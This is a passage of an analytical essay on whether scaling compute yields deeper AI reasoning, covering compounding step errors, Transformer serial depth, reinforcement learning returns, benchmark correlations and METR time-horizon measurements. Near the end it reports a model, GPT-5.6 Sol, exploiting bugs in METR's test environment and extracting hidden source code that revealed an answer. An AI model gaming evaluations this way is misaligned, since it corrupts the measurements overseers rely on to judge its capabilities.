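| Model size | Forecast from the early trend | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
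| 100 times larger | 37% | 23% |
| 10,000 times larger | 78% | 44% |

So the early trend is too optimistic. This also means multiple steps can't explain the faster-than-expected growth on the odd-pattern tasks, though they do explain why a score can look flat and then rise on an ordinary chart.

For deep reasoning, the theorem suggests looking for the step that improves most slowly. If a proof takes nine routine steps and one new idea, measuring the routine steps does little to predict when models will manage the whole proof. The theorem also assumes that every step gets easier with scale according to a known formula, and nobody has shown this for finding new ideas.

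Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use compounding to make a more optimistic point. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model can't correct a mistake, the number of steps H that it can complete with success rate s satisfies p^H = s, so

H = ln s / ln p

The number of steps a model can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success, H, is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step can therefore complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9 per cent can complete about 693. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by only 0.9 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues' time horizons could thus keep doubling while scores on short tests seem to level off, if the error rate per step keeps halving.

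The same arithmetic magnifies uncertainty in the forecast. If a model makes 5 mistakes in 1,000 test steps, its true error rate could reasonably lie between about 0.16 and 1.2 per cent. The longest task it could complete without a mistake half the time would then be anywhere from about 60 to 430 steps.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that requires many steps but no reasoning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best of these, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had at most an even chance of having got every turn right. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would not reach that point until turn 69. Within each family, larger models lasted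 longer, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking, though there were at most four sizes per family.

This task has serial depth but no novelty, because the researchers supplied both the facts and the plan. It shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it has every idea it needs, and that a forecaster can't simply calculate how long a chain a model can complete from its accuracy on the first step.

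### Are the errors independent?

Part of the reason is that accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with a perfect record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Inserting mistakes into the record lowered accuracy further, and more mistakes lowered it more. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They think it happens because a model trained to continue text tends to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

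Errors are clearly not independent here, but the effect on the horizon is less obvious. Sinha and colleagues count a run as successful only if it contains no mistakes, so nothing after the first mistake affects their measure. Self-conditioning matters in tasks that allow a model to recover, because it makes recovery harder.

Correcting mistakes can greatly raise a model's success rate on long tasks. A model that gets 95 per cent of steps right and never corrects its mistakes completes a ten-step task 60 per cent of the time. If it catches and repairs four out of five mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 1 per cent and it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Making models larger didn't stop self-conditioning, but training them to reason at length did. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps in a single turn without a chain of thought, whereas R1, the version trained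 to reason, could complete more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed over 2,100. A forecast based only on pretraining loss would have missed this improvement, because it came from a different kind of training and from more inference compute.

Steps can also be dependent because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model gets 99 per cent of steps right on half of the problems and 81 per cent on the other half, for an average of 90 per cent. It then completes 51 per cent of ten-step problems, while the simple formula gives 35 per cent. With 50 steps, it completes 30 per cent, while the formula gives 0.5 per cent.

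In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence on how errors build up. They asked models each question at least 30 times and split the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over the attempts, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the error that comes from differences between attempts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix reported bugs in real software.

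The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half, the longer attempts varied more, with little difference in accuracy. The fact that harder questions take longer therefore does not fully explain the pattern.

Random errors that accumulate along a chain would make results vary a lot between attempts, whether the errors are independent or one unlucky early step makes later mistakes more likely. The study therefore supports treating many failures on long tasks as partly random, but leaves open whether one can multiply the accuracies of the steps to predict the accuracy of the whole chain.

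Randomness affects how much inference compute helps. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA over several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but the bias didn't change. More attempts will help a model that sometimes finds the right approach, but not one that never does. High variance isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because a model with no useful idea may give a different wrong answer each time.

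Bias and variance also shrink at different speeds. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. The share of error due to variance fell with size on the easiest questions. But bias fell faster than variance on the hardest ones, so variance's share tended to rise, though the trend was noisy. A single curve fitted to total error on hard questions could therefore bend as variance becomes the larger part.

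### The best score that compute can buy

Models' scores differ for many reasons, including how well their developers trained them after pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected about 5,000 existing results and tested about 2,400 further models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98 per cent of the models' scores at each level of compute.

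The curve was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next, using four periods between 2022 and March 2025. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models that fell below the curve fitted to the previous period stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Depth | Limit at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
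| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Shallow | 83% | Mostly |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | Mostly shallow | 56% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Expert knowledge, some steps | 42% | Yes |
| BBH | Assorted reasoning puzzles | Several steps | 70% | Yes |
| MuSR | Deductions from long stories | Several steps | 54% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | Longer chains, sometimes a trick | 54% | No, it kept rising |

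This is much more orderly than the single tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined, partly because a curve for the best models ignores the weaker ones. But Zhang and colleagues compared the two periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped. They tested whether an old curve still held for new models of similar compute, which is easier than predicting models with far more. Even a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 percentage points on average across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

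Mathematics was the clear exception. In a separate fit that accounted for release dates, the maths limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end, while the MMLU-Pro limit rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Among the newest models, released up to March 2026, the maths limit had moved mainly at the high end of the compute range.

Reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers is a likelier explanation for the division than task depth alone, since the limits for BBH and MuSR held steady even though both require several steps. The curves include only pretraining compute, and models with no further training scored far below the limit on maths but close to it on MMLU-Pro.

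Leaked test questions could also raise maths scores. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the 2025 AIME by comparing models released before and after the contest. The later models did slightly better than expected from their scores on an older maths test, but with 90 models the difference could easily have been chance. The researchers found no clear sign of leakage but couldn't rule out a modest amount.

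If the gains are real, forecasts of maths performance based on pretraining compute were far too low. Someone who assumed that the early limit for a 13-billion-parameter model was due to its size would have expected later models of that size to fail nearly every hard competition problem.

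## Whether more compute buys deeper reasoning in training experiments

Zhang and colleagues mostly had to use models as developers released them, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise in maths scores came from RL, better data or longer chains of thought. Researchers who train their own models can change one of these at a time. Usually they can do this only with small models, but they learn how each kind of compute affects reasoning, particularly serial depth.

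### How many steps fit between two tokens

One of Lunt's arguments against language models is that they are wide but shallow. GPT-3 is 49,152 neurons wide at its widest point but only 96 layers deep. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it produces a token. Lunt's example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. Lunt argues that a model with 96 layers can't give the answer straight away unless it has memorised it.

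A layer is an inexact unit because it contains several operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations along the longest chain in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding up 1,024 numbers counts as 10 operations, since a machine with enough processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. By this count, Google's open Gemma 3 models can do at most 4,490 operations in a row per token at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. So 27 times as many parameters gave 2.6 times the depth. Most of these operations are parts of long sums, so the number of useful reasoning steps is far smaller.

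Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different count and give a rough formula for an ordinary Transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the number of values that represent each token inside the model, and S the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. GPT-3 has 96 layers, 12,288 values per token and room for 2,048 tokens, so its depth is 96 × (56 + 11 + 17), or about 8,100. Doubling the number of layers would double that depth, while doubling d would raise it by only 5 per cent, despite making the model roughly four times as large.

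A model's depth grows slowly with pretraining compute. Under the 2022 scaling law, a developer with 100 times the compute trains a model with about 10 times the parameters. The number of parameters grows with the number of layers times the square of the width, so if layers and width grow in step, the new model has about 2.2 times as many layers. Ten times as many layers would take a million times the compute.

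Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, about twice GPT-3's. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current models, including its flagship Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

One reply to Lunt was that the brain may be as shallow as a Transformer. People react consciously in about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron takes about one millisecond to influence the next, so a reaction can pass through at most about 200 neurons in a row. But a person who needs more steps can keep thinking, because the brain feeds its results back into itself. Lunt would have a good argument against scaling if a Transformer had to do all its reasoning between two tokens.

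### What written steps add

Inside a Transformer, results move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the model can only return a result from its top layer to its bottom layer by writing it out as a token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T intermediate tokens, a model can take about T serial steps. On the Collatz problem, for example, a model can do 111 easy steps by writing down each number in turn.

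How much this helps depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyzed this relationship for inputs of growing length n in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. One of their test problems is simulating a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of possible states and updates its state with each symbol it reads. Tracking five cups as someone swaps them is an example. Another test problem is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

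| Written steps for an input of length n | What a Transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Can't follow the cups through arbitrarily many swaps |
| About log n | Little more, and still can't solve the route problem |
| About n | Can follow the cups |
| About n² | Can solve the route problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Can solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-time algorithms |

The negative results depend on widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so a real model may still handle a fairly long list of swaps. It can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and each extra round doubles the length of the list it can handle.

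Written steps remove most of Lunt's objection about shape, but they don't help with problems that take exponential time by any method, and Lunt counts the search for insights among these. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist for a slightly idealised Transformer, and training may not find them. The number of steps can also be impractically large, since n² steps on an input of 1,000 tokens means writing a million tokens.

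*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a network that adds serial steps by running the same layers repeatedly before it answers, without writing out any reasoning. The task was again to determine whether a route exists. When the route had N links, the network did no better than chance until it was allowed N rounds through the layers, and then it was right nearly every time. The design partly guarantees this, because information can cross only one link per round. More rounds weren't enough by themselves, since the standard network managed routes of up to eight links and only a wider one managed ten.

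This network's failures with five, six and seven rounds on an eight-link route gave no sign of the coming jump, but the length of the route was enough to predict exactly where it would come.

Language models can loop in a similar way if they feed their internal state back to the first layer instead of writing a token. Sheffield and colleagues point out that 1,000 such loops would raise the depth between written tokens a thousandfold. The model wouldn't need more serial steps in total than one that writes 1,000 tokens, but each step could pass on much more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while GPT-3's internal state for one token is 12,288 numbers. Looping this way would answer Lunt's complaint that a model has to squeeze all its thinking into one word at a time, and it would also be a reason to distrust any trend fitted to models that reason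 in text.

### Having the layers and using them

Models also fail at problems that need far fewer steps than their layers allow. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 64 pretraining runs, after which the researchers asked the models about people's birth years. In the easy version, the text states the year directly. The harder version takes two steps, because the model has to follow a link before it can look up the year.

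A model that guessed would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. Without background text, all but one configuration scored within 5 percentage points of that. The exception was the Transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, which scored about 50 per cent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Changing the wording, the answer format or the subject made little difference.

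A model of that size has dozens of layers, enough for two steps, but it had hardly learned to take them. Branwen predicted something like this when he argued that reasoning lowers the loss too rarely for a model to learn it early. The 8-billion-parameter runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, some 400 times less than GPT-4, and larger models may do much better. Still, the result means that one can't predict what a model will do from the number of serial steps its architecture allows.

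Newer models seem to make better use of the computation they have. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Ryan Greenblatt had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition maths problems with no chain of thought. It got 45 per cent right. When he put meaningless text, such as a string of numbers, before the answer, it got 51 per cent, a difference far too large to be chance. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. Earlier studies had found that models released before 2024 couldn't benefit from filler.

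The filler is the same for every problem, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. It lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't add serial steps. Greenblatt's result shows that models have become better at unwritten reasoning without much change in depth, but it doesn't show whether pretraining or later training caused the improvement.

### From chess games to chess puzzles

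The most direct test of whether pretraining loss predicts reasoning comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models through all the usual stages, varied the compute at two of them, and measured how well the models solved chess puzzles. Chess suits this test because a computer can check every move and even small models play well enough for differences to show.

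They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. The largest runs used about 52 billion tokens, at four tokens per move. They then taught each model to reason before it moves. Its chain of thought listed possible continuations of the game, followed by the line it had chosen, all written as moves without any words. Finally, they trained the models with RL on puzzles, giving a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 for any mistake. They tested the models on 1,480 other puzzles whose positions were not in the training data.

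These puzzles have serial depth, because whether a move is good depends on the reply, the answer to that reply, and so on. They also have some novelty, but less than Lunt has in mind. The positions are new to the model, but tactics such as the fork appear throughout the human games it was trained on.

Pretraining loss predicted how well a model solved puzzles after RL. Shen and colleagues ranked models that had received the same amount of RL compute by loss and by puzzle score. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Loss predicted scores less well before RL. The strong correlation after RL is surprising because Lourie and colleagues found only weak links between loss and task scores. Perhaps models can't use everything they know until RL trains them to reason.

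The researchers summarise their results in a formula for the share of puzzles a model solves at the first attempt:

R = f(loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20)

C is the RL compute in FLOP. The first term is the score at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL and depends only on the pretraining loss. The second term gives the change in score for each tenfold increase in RL compute. If g is 5 percentage points, going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP adds 5 points, and going from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ adds another 5 but takes ten times as much additional compute.

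These are diminishing returns, but g grew with the number of pretraining tokens, and a little with model size. A model pretrained on more games therefore starts from a higher score and also learns faster from RL, probably because RL can only reward what a model already does occasionally. If a model tries each puzzle 16 times with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt, it will solve 81 per cent of the puzzles at least once and can learn from those. With a 0.1 per cent chance, it can learn from fewer than 2 per cent of them.

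Pretraining also had diminishing returns. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5 per cent with a small budget to 32 per cent with larger ones, because by then the model learned less from pretraining on another game than from RL on another puzzle.

The formula predicted RL runs that the researchers had left out of the fit well, once they supplied the actual pretraining loss. They also used it to calculate the best way to spend up to 10²¹ FLOP, but didn't train the larger models to check the result. The largest pretraining budget in their main series was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 300,000 times less than GPT-4's.

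The researchers repeated the experiment with text. They took 14 snapshots of a language model with 1 billion parameters as it trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly about mathematics, and gave each snapshot the same RL training on maths problems. Again, snapshots with lower loss scored higher after RL, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. This is early evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because they tested only one model size. Still, it is the best support so far for the view that better prediction leads to better reasoning, provided that reasoning means working through several dependent steps to an answer a computer can check.

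### A ceiling that is hard to see

A score can't go on rising by the same amount for ever, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of a model during RL. One can write such a curve as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has covered half the distance between them, and B sets how steep the curve is. A is the score the model would reach with unlimited RL compute. Shen and colleagues' formula describes a section of this curve before it flattens out.

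A forecaster wants to know the ceiling, A, but it barely affects the early part of the curve. The table compares two models that start at 20 per cent, one with a ceiling of 60 per cent and the other with a ceiling of 100 per cent. B is 1 for both models, and M is 100 units of compute for the first and 200 for the second.

| RL compute | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 20.4% |
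| 10 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 100 | 40% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 87% |

Up to 10 units, no realistic test could distinguish these models. Shen and colleagues had the same problem and could estimate ceilings only for their smallest RL-trained model, which had 20 million parameters.

A ceiling also applies only to one model and one training method. Among the 20-million-parameter runs, the ones with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. According to one summary of Khatri and colleagues' results, simple RL methods run into hard ceilings, while a more careful recipe scales predictably. So when a curve flattens, the developer may be able to raise the ceiling with more pretraining or a better method, but a forecaster can't predict by how much from the old model's fit.

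### The price of reinforcement learning

Ord thinks RL is an extremely inefficient way to use compute. His main evidence is OpenAI's chart of o1's AIME scores. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart for o3 supports this, showing a rise from 26 to 88 per cent as compute increased 10,000-fold.

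He then compares RL to pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two published estimates imply that getting the same improvement from inference takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, getting it from RL takes a million times the RL compute.

Ord's explanation is that RL gives the model very little information. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token, whereas in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right.

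RL was still a bargain at first, because developers started with so little of it.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total, with pretraining as 1 | Cost of the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 times the total |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

In October 2025, Ord believed that xAI had reached the third row with Grok 4 and that other companies weren't far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. Since he also thought pretraining had stalled, he saw longer chains of thought as the main remaining way to turn compute into performance. Users have to pay for those every time they use the model.

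Commenters objected that the Grok 4 chart had no numbers. They also argued that pretraining may not have stalled, because GPT-4.5, whose modest gains had disappointed people, used perhaps 10 or 15 times the compute of GPT-4, not 100 times. One commenter suggested that companies with so much money at stake would find more efficient methods. Another replied that they may well do so, but that nobody can say whether it will take 2 years or 20.

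The factor of a million is also very sensitive to the slopes. If RL needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as inference, instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 32,000. The chess study is another reason to doubt that any such exchange rate is fixed, because models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the newest models' gains in maths came mainly at the high end of pretraining compute, as one would expect if the same holds for large models.

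Ord also argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer chains of thought. In the first reasoning models, RL made chains of the same length somewhat better, but it also taught models to make good use of chains about 30 times as long. Ord regards the longer chains as giving the model more time without making it more intelligent. This distinction matters less for serial depth, because a Transformer gains serial depth by writing more steps.

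The effect of extra compute depends on whether it goes into one long chain or many separate attempts. A thousand attempts to answer the Collatz question without intermediate steps don't help, because each has to fit into the same 96 layers. Separate attempts do help with problems that a model solves occasionally, if something can pick out the right answer. If a test has equal numbers of problems that the model solves about once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase in compute lets it solve the same number of further problems.

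This gives the straight line on OpenAI's inference chart. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same kind of line from a more general model, in which a chain of thought is a partly random walk through a network of skills. In this theory, reasoning can also suddenly improve results on tasks where making the model larger no longer helps. The paper doesn't show how long the line continues on any particular task. In my example, it ends when the only problems left are ones the model never solves.

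### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether RL ever adds to the problems a model can solve or only makes the model solve them more often. Shen and colleagues trace the dispute to Yue and colleagues (2025), who gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With enough attempts, the models before RL training did at least as well as the RL-trained ones. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly strengthens ways of reasoning that the model already prefers.

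RL can increase the number of problems a model solves at the first attempt while reducing the number it solves within many attempts. For example, a model that has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt will, on average, solve 10 at the first attempt and 81 within 16. If, after RL, it solves 60 of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other 40, it will average 54 at the first attempt but only 60 within 16.

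However, a test that allows many attempts can make the original model look better at reasoning than it is. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. Other researchers also got different results. According to Shen and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that RL combines skills from pretraining into new ones, while Sun and colleagues (2025) saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

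In chess, Shen and colleagues compared the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it was also more likely to strengthen a wrong move. Consistent with this, RL clearly raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, but for all except the smallest model, the share solved within 16 attempts hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often improved the share solved within 16 attempts more than RL did.

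Yue and colleagues could point out that a move with a probability of 4 per cent isn't new, since the model would play it at least once in 100 attempts 98 per cent of the time. But if a solution needs five such moves in a row, the model would find it only about once in 10 million attempts. If RL raises the probability of each move to 50 per cent, the model finds the solution about once in 32 attempts. Making existing steps more reliable can therefore be enough to increase serial depth and task length, because it lets the model solve practically unsolvable puzzles without any new moves. It isn't enough to produce a new idea if the idea's probability is so close to zero that the model never tries it and so never gets rewarded for it.

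The chess models didn't learn to look further ahead, though. Shen and colleagues examined the chains of thought in two RL runs, with models of 20 and 50 million parameters. During RL, the models considered more alternatives, proposed better moves and more often chose the best move they had considered. But the longest line they considered stayed about the same length, and they still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves. R1 did far better in Sinha and colleagues' test, but it is thousands of times larger than the chess models and only had to follow a procedure it was given.

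## Whether shallow and deep skills improve together across models

The chess models were tiny and could do only one thing. Released models are far larger, and researchers have tested them on tasks ranging from trivia to week-long programming projects. Their scores can show whether models that do better at shallow tasks also do better at deep ones.

### Eight tests and one main dimension

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 open models on eight benchmarks. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, school science, truthfulness, several languages, maths word problems and short programming exercises. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes.

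Principal component analysis of the scores finds the weighted combination on which the models differ most, then the combination that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component was close to an overall average and explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance. The second put most weight on maths and code, and the third mainly on programming. Together, the three explained about 97 per cent.

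If all eight tests had the same spread and every pair were equally correlated, a share of 80 per cent would mean a correlation of about 0.77 between any two tests. Ruan and colleagues cite similar findings from a study by Ilić, in which one factor explained 85 per cent of performance on two public leaderboards, and one by Burnell and colleagues, in which three factors explained 82 per cent of the variation on a broader set of tests.

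They then tied these dimensions to compute. With a single dimension S, their model is

S = θ log C + ν

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(βS + α))

C is training compute. The constants θ and ν depend on the model family, because some developers get more ability from the same compute, while β and α depend on the test. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which accounted for over 90 per cent of its variation.

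The second equation is an S-curve. If βS + α is −6 at some amount of compute and grows by 3 with each tenfold increase, the scores are 0.2, 5, 50 and 95 per cent. Someone who tested one model at each of these amounts of compute might well call the ability emergent. Ruan and colleagues could fill in the points between by putting many model families on one scale.

Four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent (three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian) all followed smooth S-curves. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the performance of stronger ones much better than raw compute did. Predictions published in May 2024 also held up well against 20 newer models that September.

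They also ran a test closer to deep skills, using ordinary benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents, which take actions over many rounds to complete a task. The predictions were accurate even though both models did much better than any model used for the fit. Scores on short programming exercises were especially predictive. This is good evidence that some shallow scores predict success on longer tasks, though the agents of 2024 were poor by today's standards.

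Lourie and colleagues found that loss predicts many task scores poorly. Scores on one test seem to predict scores on another better than loss does, perhaps because they already reflect how well a model turns what it learned into answers.

### Why the tests agree

Among children aged 4 to 14, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, not because height improves vocabulary.

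A model's release date can have the same effect. Suppose one team at a company works on factual knowledge and another on reasoning, and each makes steady progress independently. Scores on the two skills would be strongly correlated across five years of models, and one component would explain most of the variance. If the reasoning team then got stuck while knowledge scores kept rising, a forecaster who relied on the correlation would wrongly predict further progress in reasoning.

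Comparing models within a family mostly removes this problem, because they use the same methods and usually come out at about the same time. Ruan and colleagues' compute results held within families, so release date can't be the whole explanation. But a family's models share their training text, and developers choose that text partly to improve the skills people test. Spending more compute on a mixture rich in maths, code and general knowledge will improve all three together. A developer who changes the mixture, or adds RL for one subject, can make the skills improve at different rates. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the limit on maths scores rose much faster than the limit on broad knowledge.

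The method also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If Ruan and colleagues had added a ninth test that required new scientific ideas, and every model had scored zero, the scores would have had no variance and the components would have stayed the same. The deepest of their eight tests used maths word problems that take a few steps to solve. The 97 per cent therefore mostly describes how shallow skills vary together, because the tests required only a little serial depth and hardly any novelty.

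### One number for each model

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. According to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

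Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had measured, a five-point increase corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points a year, every 3.7 months.

Scoring each model with a single index number only makes sense if a common factor underlies both shallow and deep skills, so the index's steady rise can't show that such a factor exists. If most of the tests measure routine work, a model that does it very well but is very bad at finding new ideas will still score well.

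Growth in the index can also speed up when growth in compute doesn't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that Anthropic shared with outside researchers. It found that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

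Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. But if METR is right about training compute, a forecaster who had fitted the index to compute before October 2025 would have underestimated the following year by almost half.

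### How METR measures task length

Time horizons measure something closer to deep reasoning than an average of short tests does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has an AI agent attempt each task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results:

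P = 1 / (1 + (T / h)^b)

P is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time T, and b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

Kwa and colleagues originally estimated, in March 2025, that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and found that they had doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024, though in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described the new pace as about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a large share of compute and developers could no longer scale it up so cheaply.

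By then METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

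Cheating caused even more uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. The horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts. At a doubling time of four months, that range covers about a year and a half of progress.

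METR published results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This is still about tenfold a year, so the expected slowdown isn't visible yet, although a trend fitted over several years would be slow to show one.

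### Success half the time, or four times in five

Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that in August 2025 METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two figures imply that b is about 0.8, which one can use to extend the curve.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
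| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | half a minute (calculated) |

METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more, mostly very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

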